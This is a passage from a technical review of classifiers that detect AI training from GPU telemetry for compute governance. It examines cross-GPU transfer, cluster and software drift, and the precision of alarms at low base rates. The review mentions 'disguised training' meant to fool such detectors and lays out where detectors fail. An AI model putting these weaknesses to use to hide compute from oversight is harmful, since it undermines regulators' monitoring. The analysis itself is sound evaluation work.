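The nine NVML readings, taken once a second, are GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processors and the memory, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. The corpus has 1,404 runs. (Inference is the use of a finished model, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

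| Kind of run | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | ResNet on small images, GPT-2, BERT, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to resemble other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

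Most runs were short. The corpus has 445,310 rows of readings, an average of about 317 per run, or a little over five minutes.

Rahman and Tajdari compute 166 features from each window. They calculate 13 statistics for each of the nine readings, such as the mean, maximum and skew, which gives 117 features. The rest include autocorrelations, which measure how closely a reading resembles its own values some seconds earlier, and measures of how quickly a job fills the memory. Ten of the 13 statistics depend on the absolute size of the reading, so at least 90 of the 166 features are level features.

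A random forest trained on data from all nine GPU models correctly labeled 98.21% of 30-second windows as training or not training, using the five-way split by whole runs described earlier. XGBoost scored 98.14% and a support vector machine 96.19%. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary between the two classes, scored 89.81%. Every GPU model in these tests also supplied training data, so the scores measure accuracy on new runs but not on new GPU models.

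### Training on eight GPU models and testing on the ninth

The next table gives the accuracy in percent for each GPU model, first for a forest trained on other runs from the same model, then for one trained only on runs from the other eight models. The last column lists the models of the same generation that remained in the training data.

| Tested on | Generation | Memory | Trained on same model | Trained on other eight | Relatives in training data |
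|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB | Ampere | 40 GB | 100.00 | 100.00 | A100 80 GB |
| A100 80 GB | Ampere | 80 GB | 100.00 | 100.00 | A100 40 GB |
| H100 80 GB | Hopper | 80 GB | 99.43 | 100.00 | H100 NVL, H200 |
| H100 NVL | Hopper | 94 GB | 99.52 | 100.00 | H100 80 GB, H200 |
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | 99.73 | 100.00 | Both H100s |
| B200 | Blackwell | 192 GB | 99.55 | 99.80 | RTX 5080, RTX 5090 |
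| RTX 5090 | Blackwell | 32 GB | 97.57 | 100.00 | RTX 5080, B200 |
| RTX 5080 | Blackwell | 16 GB | 99.93 | 100.00 | RTX 5090, B200 |
| RTX 4050 Laptop | Ada Lovelace | 6 GB | 95.14 | 100.00 | None |

Sixteen of these 18 scores are higher than the pooled 98.21%. The pooled figure must include disguised training, on which detection is weaker, and that would explain the difference. Rahman and Tajdari state that the figure covers all 1,396 runs with at least five readings, and only 983 runs in the corpus are not disguised. They nevertheless introduce it as a baseline without disguised work.

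The table almost certainly leaves it out. The pooled test had about 474 errors in 26,496 windows. If the table covered the same windows, forests trained without data from the target GPU would have made at most 53 errors, even if every window came from the B200. It isn't credible that removing the target GPU's data would eliminate eight-ninths of the errors. Rahman and Tajdari report that a pooled forest is 100% accurate on new runs that are not disguised, which is consistent with the table's scores.

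The two results come from different forests. The forest behind the 98.21% mislabels 3.06% of non-training work as training. None of that work is disguised, so the same forest can't also be perfect on ordinary runs. Presumably Rahman and Tajdari trained the forests in the table on ordinary runs alone. Adding disguised examples to the training data seems to make a forest more likely to mistake ordinary inference for training. A regulator would want the forest trained with disguised examples, but it has no leave-one-GPU-out scores for individual GPU models.

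Rahman and Tajdari give the B200's leave-one-GPU-out score as 99.4% in their text but 99.80% in their table. They may have misread the table, where only the H100 80 GB's same-model result rounds to 99.4%, or kept a figure from an earlier draft. The error rate is three times as high in the text (0.6%) as in the table (0.2%), but the difference could be trivial in practice. The average run supplies about 19 windows, so if the B200 has a typical share of the data, a single misclassified run could account for either error rate.

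### Familiar programs and related chips

In every row, a forest trained without data from the target GPU does at least as well as one trained only on that data. On the RTX 4050, the first scores 100% and the second 95.14%. If the unfamiliar chip were the main difficulty, the forest trained only on the target GPU should do better.

The likely explanation is that a new chip in this test mostly runs familiar workloads. The corpus has 983 ordinary runs of roughly 90 distinct workloads, or about 11 runs per workload. When Rahman and Tajdari hold out the RTX 4050, the forest can learn most of its scripts from the other eight GPU models. When they train on the RTX 4050 alone, the test group may contain a script's only run on that card, so the forest has to classify an unfamiliar program after learning from a small set of others.

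Accuracy drops somewhat on an unfamiliar program, even on familiar hardware. As mentioned earlier, it averaged 97.6% when ordinary workloads were held out of training one at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, got a similar result with a very different instrument. They measured the current flowing to an H200 ten million times a second and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models absent from the training data. They used a single H200, so their result doesn't show how accuracy would change on a different chip.

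A harder test would use a GPU and a program that are both missing from the training data. For example, a researcher could train without any runs on the B200 or any runs of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and then test on Whisper running on the B200. Rahman and Tajdari already have the telemetry to do this for hundreds of combinations. Until someone runs this test, the leave-one-GPU-out table mainly shows that a forest can recognize known programs on new hardware.

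All but one of the target GPUs also share a generation with a GPU in the training data. When the A100 80 GB is the target, the training data includes the A100 40 GB, and when one of the three Hopper cards is the target, it includes the other two. The exception is the RTX 4050, where the 100% score is encouraging, but the RTX 4050 is a small laptop chip that runs only the smaller jobs.

The B200 row is perhaps the most informative. The B200 has more memory than any other card in the study, and the other two Blackwell models are consumer cards with 32 GB or less. A forest trained on the other eight models therefore has no examples of memory use above 141 GB. New flagship chips usually exceed the range of earlier models in this way. The B200 is also the only model with a score below 100%, although 99.8% is still very high and one row can't establish a pattern. Holding out whole generations would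 reveal more, for instance by training on Ampere and Hopper cards and testing on all three Blackwell models.

Earlier work on another signal suggests that accuracy on an unseen GPU depends a good deal on whether the training data includes closely related models. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable and trained a neural network to identify which type of layer was running at each moment. They then held out one GPU model at a time from a group of six. Accuracy was high for three variants of the GTX 1080, each of which had two close relatives in the training data, but poor for older cards such as the GTX 960 when the training data came from newer ones.

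Maia and colleagues also trained a classifier on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another in a different computer. It labeled 94.5% of the signal correctly, compared with 96.8% when they trained and tested on a single Titan V. So a classifier works nearly as well on a second copy of the same GPU model, and it can work on variants of the same design, but it can still fail when the gap between generations is larger. The researchers kept the software constant, so software differences can't explain the failures.

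The eight scores of 100% are also based on far fewer independent cases than the thousands of windows tested, because windows from the same run resemble one another. It is better to count runs. If the ordinary runs were spread evenly over the nine GPU models, each model would have about 109. With no errors in 109 independent runs, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Repeated runs of one script aren't fully independent either, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

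### Training on one GPU model

Rahman and Tajdari also trained a forest on each GPU model separately and tested it on each of the others, which makes 72 pairs. Accuracy was above 90% in all 30 pairs of datacenter cards, including when the forest was trained on the A100 and tested on the B200, which is two generations newer. A forest trained and tested on the same datacenter card scores at least 99.4%, so changing the card lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

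That is better than the differences between the A100's and H100's power sensors might suggest. With only two classes to tell apart, the classifier apparently has enough other evidence to compensate for most of those differences.

Transfer was weaker whenever the training or test GPU was a consumer card. Forests trained on one of the three consumer models often scored below 50% on datacenter cards. A single badly placed threshold can push a two-class classifier below the 50% expected from random guessing.

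Suppose a classifier consists of a single rule, learned on a laptop GPU: if average power is above 40 W, the job is training. The wattages below are invented. (For comparison, the RTX 5080 in the study, a desktop card, idles at about 22 W.)

| Job | Windows | Laptop GPU | Datacenter GPU | Rule's answer on the datacenter GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 20 | 5 W | 75 W | Training (wrong) |
| Inference | 40 | 30 W | 300 W | Training (wrong) |
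| Training | 40 | 50 W | 600 W | Training (right) |

On the laptop GPU, the rule is right for all 100 windows. The datacenter GPU draws more than 40 W even when idle, so the rule labels every window as training and is right for only 40 out of 100. Its accuracy there equals the share of training windows in the test data, so a different mix of jobs would change the score even with the same rule and GPU.

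The datacenter GPU's readings still separate the jobs perfectly, and a threshold of 450 W would restore 100% accuracy. But the rule now gives both kinds of job the same output, because 75 W and 600 W are both above 40 W. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a user can make their classifier stricter or more lenient by changing the estimated probability of training at which it raises an alarm. That adjustment can't help here, since every window gets the same probability. The developer needs either some readings from the new card to set the threshold, or features that don't depend on absolute watts. For a related reason, Rahman and Tajdari drop level features from one stage of the classifier they propose for deployment.

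A real forest combines 400 trees and many features, so it would rarely fail this completely. But memory creates the same problem as power, because a forest trained on the 6 GB RTX 4050 can't tell a 10 GB job from a 100 GB job by memory used.

The results fit this explanation. Training makes up 446 of the 983 ordinary runs, or 45%. If a forest trained on a consumer card labeled every window from a datacenter card "training", it would score about 45%, assuming equally long runs and the same mix of jobs on every GPU model. In the opposite direction, a forest trained on a datacenter card would always receive low power readings from a laptop GPU. If it labeled every window "not training", it would score about 55%. Rahman and Tajdari describe transfer as weak in both directions, but mention scores below 50% only for forests trained on consumer cards. Counting false alarms and missed training runs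 for each pair would show whether the explanation is correct.

A score well below 45% would need a different explanation. Readings typical of training on the old card would have to be typical of inference on the new one, and vice versa. This can happen with utilization, for example, if a fast card spends most of a training job waiting for data but stays busy during inference.

Rahman and Tajdari consider transfer from a single GPU model irrelevant to governance, because a regulator could gather telemetry from many kinds of GPU. Their argument is reasonable for a regulator with such access, but less reassuring for anyone who has only the V100 benchmark or must monitor a chip that differs from all earlier ones as much as a datacenter card differs from a laptop GPU.

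### Naming the network is harder

Rahman and Tajdari ask only whether a GPU is training a model, whereas a classifier for the MIT benchmark has to identify which of 26 networks is being used. High transfer accuracy on the two-way task doesn't imply high accuracy on the 26-way one.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. If 26 networks had average power draws spread evenly from 100 W to 300 W, neighboring networks would be 8 W apart. The card-to-card sensor error of about 5% is 12.5 W at 250 W, so readings from two V100s running the same network could differ by more than the gap between neighboring networks on one card. The same error would hardly affect a rule that separates inference at 300 W from training at 600 W. Real classifiers also use other features, but telling 26 networks apart requires finer distinctions in those features too.

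The closest available test of identifying neural networks across GPU models comes from research on stealing trade secrets. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2023) tested whether someone with access to a GPU's activity records could work out which network was running. The data came from a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000, which both belong to Turing, the generation between the V100's and the A100's.

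Anwar and colleagues used nvprof, an NVIDIA profiling tool that lists the kernels a job runs and the time it spends in each. Networks with different layers use different kernels, so these lists reveal much more than power or utilization telemetry. For the comparison below, they used the 25 most informative kernel features. They trained the classifier on image-recognition networks with 1,000 output categories and tested it on versions with ten. This change applies in every column, so the first column is the baseline for the effect of the GPU. All figures are percentages.

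| Classifier | Exact network, T4 to T4 | Exact network, T4 to RTX 8000 | Exact network, RTX 8000 to T4 | Family, T4 to RTX 8000 | Family, RTX 8000 to T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 96.7 |
| Random forest | 100 | 45.3 | 42.5 | 59.7 | 81.4 |
| Nearest neighbors | 100 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Logistic regression | 100 | 28.5 | 34.1 | 48.1 | 78.5 |
| Neural network | 95.2 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 31.1 | 32.5 |

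A random forest with perfect accuracy on one GPU lost more than half that accuracy on another GPU from the same generation. Its accuracy was still far above chance, which is about 2% for the 56 networks in the same-GPU test. Some of the loss may be due to differences other than the chips, because one GPU, a T4, was in Google's cloud and the other, an RTX 8000, was in a local server.

Anwar and colleagues summarize their result as 75% accuracy across GPUs, which is the better of their two naive Bayes scores. Naive Bayes was almost 30 percentage points more accurate than a random forest on the second GPU. But five of the seven methods they tried scored 100% on the T4, so an analyst without labeled data from the second GPU would have had no reason to choose naive Bayes over the random forest.

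Coarser labels transferred better. Naive Bayes identified the network's family, such as ResNet or VGG, about 96% of the time in both directions. This supports the idea that two-way classification should lose less accuracy on a new chip than 26-way classification. It also suggests that a classifier trained on V100s might still recognize a U-Net on an A100 even when it could no longer tell which of the nine versions was running.

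On an unseen GPU model, a classifier would probably do worse with ordinary telemetry than with kernel features. When Anwar and colleagues restricted a random forest to clock speeds, temperature and power on the T4, it identified the correct network out of 60 in 61.3% of test cases, despite perfect accuracy on its training data. They attribute the gap to conditions specific to individual runs. Their test across GPUs excluded those readings, so it does not directly measure how well they transfer.

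Kernel features may not carry over to a new GPU generation either. Two of the three most informative features are running times of a kernel whose name begins with "volta". NVIDIA's libraries often use different kernels on newer chips, so those two features could be missing on an A100.

### The missing V100 test

No published study appears to have trained a classifier on V100 telemetry and tested it on an A100 or later GPU. The closest result is from Rahman and Tajdari's study, in which a classifier trained on A100 telemetry and tested on a B200 was more than 90% accurate at two-way classification.

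The V100 may be a worse source than the A100. Its tensor cores don't support TF32, while those of all nine GPU models in that study do, so none of the 72 pairs tests a move from hardware without TF32 to hardware with it. *Easy Multi-Precision Acceleration via Vectorization* (Byun, Luszczek and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the same simple programs on several generations of hardware. In Python, a 32-bit matrix multiplication ran 35 times as fast on a machine with two B200s as on one with two V100s, while a test of memory speed ran only six times as fast. A job that mixes the two kinds of work would divide its time between them very differently on the two machines, which would change the shape of its telemetry as well as the level.

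The published V100 data has no labeled inference jobs, so it isn't enough to train a detector that separates training from inference. It could still support a more limited test of a detector trained on other data. The MIT benchmark and Rahman and Tajdari's corpus share five readings: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, GPU temperature and power draw. A researcher could retrain the forest on those five, reduce the V100 data to one reading a second, and count how many of the 3,430 jobs the forest labels as training. That would measure how often the forest misses training on an older chip, but not how often it raises false alarms.

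New runs would be more useful. Byun and colleagues report that MIT SuperCloud now has V100, H100 NVL and B200 machines that all run the same modern software. The MIT group could run the 26 benchmark networks on all three, train a classifier on the V100 telemetry, and test it on telemetry from the other two. A classifier trained on each newer chip would provide the baseline.

The V100 runs would have to be new as well, because the published ones date from 2021 or earlier and used older software. Even then, the GPU model wouldn't be the only difference, because the B200 machines are in a separate facility and have 128 CPU cores instead of the V100 machines' 40. The difference in cores could change how long each GPU waits for data.

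Adding the V100 to the two-way study would take little work or GPU time. NVML supplies all nine readings on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation, including the V100, and the scripts are public. The whole corpus took about 117 GPU-hours, an average of 13 per GPU model. The planned follow-up has other aims. The budget on its project page, Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, is for six RTX 3090s, which are consumer cards from the same generation as the A100.

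A large cluster could also produce patterns missing from a classifier's training data, even if that data came from the same GPU model. Every run in Rahman and Tajdari's corpus used one computer with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. Training that spans many computers has to send data over the network between them, and the GPUs may pause while they wait.

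## Does a classifier hold up on another cluster, software stack or day?

A classifier can fail even on the chip that supplied its training data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded one H200 over several days and found that a statistical description of a job from one day often didn't fit the same kind of job on another day. Telemetry also varies between GPUs of the same model, because individual cards differ and clusters cool, limit, monitor and use them differently.

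### Cards of the same model

*ClusterBench* (2026), which presents a framework for testing whole clusters, explains that small manufacturing differences change how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. A GPU's power controller raises the clock speed until the card reaches its top clock speed or its power limit. A chip that needs more power at a given speed reaches the power limit sooner and runs slower.

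Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, ran the same programs on most of the GPUs in five large clusters. On the three clusters with V100s (Summit, Longhorn and Vortex), the time for one large matrix multiplication varied by 8% or 9% between cards (the range without outliers, divided by the median). Two Vortex cards both ran at about 44°C and drew nearly the same average power, but one had a median clock of 1,327 MHz and the other 1,440 MHz.

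Other programs produced a different pattern on Longhorn:

| Program | Variation in speed | Variation in power |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 training, four GPUs | 22% | 104% |
| ResNet-50 training, one GPU | 14% | 24% |
| BERT training, four GPUs | 8% | 87% |
| LAMMPS, a molecular simulation | under 1% | 20% |
| PageRank, a graph analysis | 1% | 22% |

The matrix multiplication pushes most cards to their power limit, so they draw similar power and differ in clock speed. The programs in the table let most cards run at their top clock of 1,530 MHz, and the cards differ in power instead. The MIT benchmark records power but not clock speed, so it captures little of the card-to-card variation for the heaviest jobs but a good deal of it for lighter ones.

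This variation is large compared with the differences between networks. BERT's median power was about 40 W below ResNet-50's, but ResNet-50's power varied between cards by more than its median. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50's mixture of heavy and light kernels. Waiting probably contributes too, because in synchronized training the faster GPUs wait for the slowest and draw less power while they wait. The variation fell to 24% when each job used one GPU and so had no others to wait for.

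Newer chips vary as well. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 production GPUs, from V100s to H200s. The times varied by 1.6% to 14% between cards, depending on the hardware and its surroundings, and by 1% to 6.5% between repetitions on one card. Their A100s differed by about 500 MHz in clock speed and 140 W in power, which is at least 35% of an A100's rated power limit.

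Speed differences between individual cards tend to persist. On Summit, repeated runs on the same card typically differed by 0.12% in speed. Eight of the ten slowest cards for matrix multiplication on Longhorn were also outliers for ResNet-50. *PAL* (2024), a job scheduler designed around these differences, treats them as stable over time.

Because the differences between cards last, a developer can prepare for them by collecting data from many cards. The MIT benchmark comes from a cluster of 448 V100s, so its data probably cover most of the variation among V100s elsewhere. Data from a single card cover none of it, but a classifier trained on one card can still work nearly as well on another, as it did between the two GTX 1080s in Maia and colleagues' experiment.

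Stable differences between nodes can also mislead a classifier within its own cluster. If someone runs every BERT job on the same few nodes, the classifier may learn to recognize the nodes instead of BERT.

### Cooling, repairs and power limits

GPU temperature depends heavily on the cluster. When Sinha and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on V100s, the median temperature was 46°C on water-cooled Vortex and 66°C on air-cooled Longhorn. Two of the seven sensors in the MIT benchmark measure temperature, so a decision tree that splits on one of them at 55°C would partly separate cool clusters from hot ones.

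Heat affects the other readings too, because a hot card lowers its clock speed to protect itself. Golden and colleagues collected NVIDIA's throttling codes during 1,000 repetitions of a matrix multiplication and attributed 76% of the clock changes to thermal limits. On Longhorn, some cards drew only about 250 W while most others drew near 300 W running the same program.

A repair can change a cluster's telemetry. *Green500* (2026), an account of preparing a cluster for a ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers, describes H100s that slowed down because of defective thermal pads, which should carry heat away from the chip. A classifier trained before the repair would have learned partly from data affected by the fault.

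Operators can also cap the power of each GPU. Li and colleagues estimated that a 150 W cap on SuperCloud, the MIT system that produced the benchmark, would leave more than 60% of jobs unaffected. Fewer than 10% of jobs drew more than 150 W on average, and the cap would make these jobs harder to tell apart. For example, two networks that average 180 W and 240 W on uncapped GPUs would both average at most 150 W under the cap, and their training steps would take longer.

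A power cap also increases the differences between cards. When Sinha and colleagues lowered the limit on 12 V100s from 300 W to 150 W, the variation in speed rose from 9% to 18%.

### What the monitoring software records

Clusters record telemetry at very different rates. SuperCloud takes a reading every 100 milliseconds, while Rahman and Tajdari took one every second. Perlmutter takes one every 10 seconds, and Cankur and colleagues note that users can't change this interval. A one-minute window contains 540 readings in the MIT benchmark but six on Perlmutter.

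With a reading every 10 seconds, any cycle shorter than 20 seconds appears at a false frequency. Most training steps are shorter than that, so features based on periodicity no longer reflect the true step time. A developer can drop readings from frequently sampled data to match a cluster that samples less often, but can't recover readings that were never taken.

A classifier can still be accurate with few readings. Rahman and Tajdari's was 98.15% accurate with five-second windows, which hold about five readings each, and 98.21% accurate with 30-second windows. But in each case the classifier was trained and tested on windows of the same length. A mismatch between training and use is probably a bigger problem than a low sampling rate in itself.

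Some clusters keep no time series. Weakley, Michael and colleagues, in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, describe a script at Indiana University that runs at the end of each job and saves a short summary for every process, including the share of time the GPU was active and the peak memory used. A classifier that needs 30-second windows couldn't run on these records. Weakley and colleagues also surveyed other computing centers and received 11 replies. Eight centers tracked GPU utilization, mostly with their own scripts, and only one used DCGM.

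Columns with the same name can contain different quantities. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses "memory utilization" to mean the share of memory capacity in use, whereas Li and colleagues follow NVIDIA's definition.

Monitoring systems can also attach readings to the wrong job. At Indiana University, when two single-GPU jobs ran on one node at the same time, the monitoring script sometimes credited both jobs with the activity of both GPUs. On the university's newer cluster, Big Red 200, the job scheduler numbered the GPUs in the opposite order from the devices, so readings went to the wrong jobs. The staff fixed both problems. Faults like these put wrong labels in training data and cause deployed classifiers to raise alarms about the wrong user.

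### Shared GPUs and idle GPUs

Several jobs can share one GPU by taking turns (time-slicing), running at the same time (NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service) or occupying separate partitions with their own processors and memory (Multi-Instance GPU).

NVML's basic readings for power, utilization and memory describe the whole card, so when jobs share a card, the readings combine their signatures. Suppose two inference services each keep a kernel running 40% of the time, independently. If they can run at the same time without slowing each other down, the card's utilization is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. A classifier trained only on cards running one job has no examples of such a mixture.

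SuperCloud didn't put two jobs on one GPU during Li and colleagues' study, so the MIT benchmark can't show how GPU sharing affects a classifier. Perlmutter gives each job a whole node with four GPUs, even if the job needs only one. Cankur and colleagues found that 12% of Perlmutter's four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. If an analyst labeled every GPU's telemetry with its job's label, three-quarters of the series from those jobs would be labeled as a running program but come from idle GPUs.

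### Drivers and frameworks

A cluster's software changes more often than its chips. Li and colleagues say their biggest operational challenge is keeping the software up to date. Twice a year, SuperCloud's staff release a new fixed set of library versions, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, which most users build their neural networks with. A classifier in use for two years would therefore have to handle about four new sets.

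A framework translates a user's script into GPU kernels, and a new version may choose different ones. It might combine several small kernels into one, which removes the brief pauses between them and raises utilization. It might also switch TF32 on or off, which makes tensor-core activity appear or disappear on an A100.

A driver update can change the readings without changing the job. One update changed the RTX 3090's averaging window for power from 100 milliseconds back to one second. If a job takes 2.5 steps a second and its actual power swings by 100 W within each step, that update would reduce the recorded swing from 90 W to 13 W. A classifier that relied on this variation would lose most of its signal.

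### One H200 on different days

Kimpson's experiment shows how much a signal can change even on the same physical chip. Kimpson clamped a current probe around a supply cable of an H200, recorded about 200,000 samples a second, and divided the signal into five-second windows. Each window had 25 features, all shape features.

The job was decoding, the stage of inference in which a language model generates its answer one token at a time. For each of three runs on different days, Kimpson built a reference from ten windows spread over about four minutes, then flagged windows that didn't resemble it. On average, Kimpson flagged 11% of the remaining windows from the same run as the reference and 29% of decoding windows from other days.

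The 11% is the baseline, since a reference built from ten windows will reject some normal work. The other 18 percentage points reflect differences between the recordings, some of which may come from how Kimpson set up the runs. For two runs that followed the same protocol two days apart, the reference built from each run flagged 22% of the other.

The chip, the probe and the kind of work were the same throughout, so a change of hardware can't explain the increase. Temperature or background software could have changed between days, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause. Kimpson calls the check exploratory. With a larger reference recorded over several days, less than 1% of decoding was flagged, though under a different rule. A short recording from a single day can make a job look more uniform than it is.

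### Two classifiers that disagree about prompts

Kimpson also refit and tested two random forests, using the recordings of electrical current and the training method that Gargiulo and Kulp had released. Those recordings also came from an H200. Kimpson fit one forest to recordings of ordinary training, inference and non-AI work, and the other to those plus recordings of disguised training. The table gives the percentage of Kimpson's windows that each forest labeled as training.

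| Actual work | Forest trained on ordinary work | Forest also trained on disguised work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 100 |
| Decoding | 0 | 0 |
| Prefill | 2.4 | 100 |

Prefill is the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, before it generates the answer in the decoding stage. The chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decoding. Prefill's load on the GPU is therefore more like that of training, and a forest that learned a broader class of training workloads would plausibly classify prefill as training.

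The two forests classify ordinary training and decoding identically, so a test on only those jobs could not distinguish them. Even a test that included prefill could miss the problem. Kimpson's data has five decoding windows for every prefill window, so the second forest's false-positive rate for inference as a whole is 16.7%, which is under the 20% limit in Kimpson's check. On a server that spent half its time on prefill, the rate would be 50%.

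Neither forest was tested on a new GPU model. The workloads did change, and Kimpson's equipment used a lower sampling rate and different filtering. Kimpson's refitted forests were also less accurate than the originals on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, at 91% instead of 97%. These differences make it hard to say exactly why the forests give different results for prefill. They are also typical when someone uses a published classifier at another site.

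### Different users, different jobs

Even if every job produced identical telemetry everywhere, the mixture of jobs would differ between clusters. The table compares four of them.

| | SuperCloud | Carbonate | Big Red 200 | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | MIT | Indiana University | Indiana University | US Department of Energy laboratory |
| GPUs | 448 V100 | 104 V100, 16 P100 | 256 A100 | 7,168 A100 |
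| Typical work | Mostly deep learning | AI, genomics, student projects | Climate, materials and astrophysics simulations | Scientific computing, mostly in 64-bit arithmetic |
| GPU utilization | Median 16% | Mean 26% with Big Red 200, excluding jobs that never used a GPU | See Carbonate | Median 38% for single-node jobs |

The utilization figures aren't strictly comparable because each team discarded different jobs. Cankur and colleagues excluded Perlmutter jobs that lasted less than three minutes or had average utilization below 1%. At Indiana, 53% of the jobs that requested a GPU never used it, and mean utilization is 11% with those jobs included and 26% without them. A developer who trains a classifier on filtered data and then monitors every job will encounter many idle GPUs that were missing from the training data.

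The clusters also differ in how their jobs use the chips. Cankur and colleagues classified 81% of Perlmutter's jobs in March 2025 as memory-bound, meaning that memory bandwidth limits them more than arithmetic speed. They classified jobs by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. For 64-bit arithmetic on a 40 GB A100, a job is memory-bound below about 6.2 operations per byte, which is the chip's peak speed of 9.7 trillion operations a second divided by its memory bandwidth of 1.555 trillion bytes a second.

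By this 64-bit measure, a neural network that does all its arithmetic on 16-bit tensor cores counts as memory-bound no matter how heavily it uses them. However, Cankur and colleagues found similar overall proportions with other number formats. On SuperCloud, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that the median job used 16% of the GPU's processing time and only 2% of its memory bandwidth, and concluded that jobs there lean toward computation.

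On Perlmutter, memory-bound jobs also tend to use more energy than compute-bound jobs for the same GPU time. A classifier that learned to associate high average power with neural networks could therefore mislabel many of Perlmutter's simulations as AI.

The share of AI work varies most. Across the two Indiana clusters combined, AI programs accounted for 53% of the program runs that Weakley and colleagues classified and 63% of the running time. On Perlmutter, machine learning made up only 2.62% of jobs, according to Cankur's *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*.

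The mix of jobs can also change within one cluster. Carbonate had hardly any jobs with utilization above about 65% in the first half of 2022, but a group of them appeared in the second half. Weakley and colleagues suggest that the users, their workloads or their skills had changed. They also found that several surges in job submissions coincided with the start of a semester. SuperCloud gets busier before the deadlines of major machine-learning conferences. A classifier trained on data from a quiet month may therefore be applied to a different mix of jobs a few months later.

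### How the job mix changes the value of an alarm

When training is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier detects 98.90% of training windows (its recall) and mislabels 3.06% of other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 97.39%, but training makes up 867 of their 1,404 runs, a much higher share than many clusters would have.

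Let π be the share of windows that are training, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. By Bayes' formula,

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

The next table applies the formula to 10,000 windows, keeping *R* and *F* at Rahman and Tajdari's values.

| Share of training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 5% | 495 | 291 | 63% |
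| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |

The classifier separates the two kinds of work equally well in all three rows. At a 1% share, though, there are 99 windows of other work for every window of training, so even a small false-positive rate produces more false positives than correct detections, although the classifier detects nearly all the training. To restore 97% precision without losing recall, a developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.03%, a hundredth of its present value.

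If Perlmutter's 2.62% were the share of training windows, precision would be 47%. The true share could be higher or lower, because long jobs produce more windows than short ones and some machine-learning jobs are inference.

If the developer knows the share of training on the new cluster, there is a simple correction. Let *p* be the probability of training that the classifier gives for a window, *s* the share of training in its training data, and *t* the share on the new cluster. The corrected probability is

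*p*′ = *p*(*t*/*s*) / [*p*(*t*/*s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*)].

With more than two job types, the developer multiplies each type's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The value of *s* depends on how the developer trained the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari weight their examples so that training and other work count equally, which makes *s* 50% whatever the number of runs. Suppose 1% of the windows on a cluster are training, and their forest gives one window a 90% probability of being training. The corrected probability is 8%. For it to reach 50%, the original probability must be 99%, which requires roughly 396 of the forest's 400 trees to vote for training. If only one window in 1,000 were training, all 400 trees would have to vote for it.

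The correction makes alarms more trustworthy by requiring stronger evidence, so the classifier will also miss more real training. The correction depends on accurate probabilities and assumes that each kind of work produces the same readings as before.

That assumption can fail even if only the job mix changes, because "not training" covers many kinds of work with different error rates. If prefill makes up 5% of the non-training windows on a new cluster, and a classifier labels all of it as training, as Kimpson's second forest did, the false-positive rate is at least 5%. If training's share is 1% and recall is the same as before, precision is then at most 17%. If prefill windows also score as high as real training windows, neither the correction nor a stricter threshold can separate them.

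## How do batch size and numerical precision change a job's signature?

Batch size and numerical precision, both set in a job's script, can change its telemetry about as much as a new chip does. Batch size is the number of examples (images, passages of text or users' requests) that the GPU processes together. Numerical precision is the number of bits the GPU uses for each number. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained the image network ResNet-152 twice on one computer with eight H100s. With 512 images per batch, average GPU utilization was 36% and the computer's median power draw was 4.68 kW. With 4,096 images, the figures were 77% and 6.26 kW.

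In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used those measurements and others to identify distinct power signatures for image networks and transformers, the family that includes language models. But the two ResNet runs differed by 1.58 kW, and the large-batch ResNet run drew only 1.66 kW less than a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model. A classifier that relies on average power to recognize an architecture would need to be trained on each architecture at several batch sizes.

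### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates whether arithmetic or memory limits a calculation:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Speed rises linearly with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak rate, then stays flat. It levels off at the chip's balance point, which is the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. Calculations with intensity below this point are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

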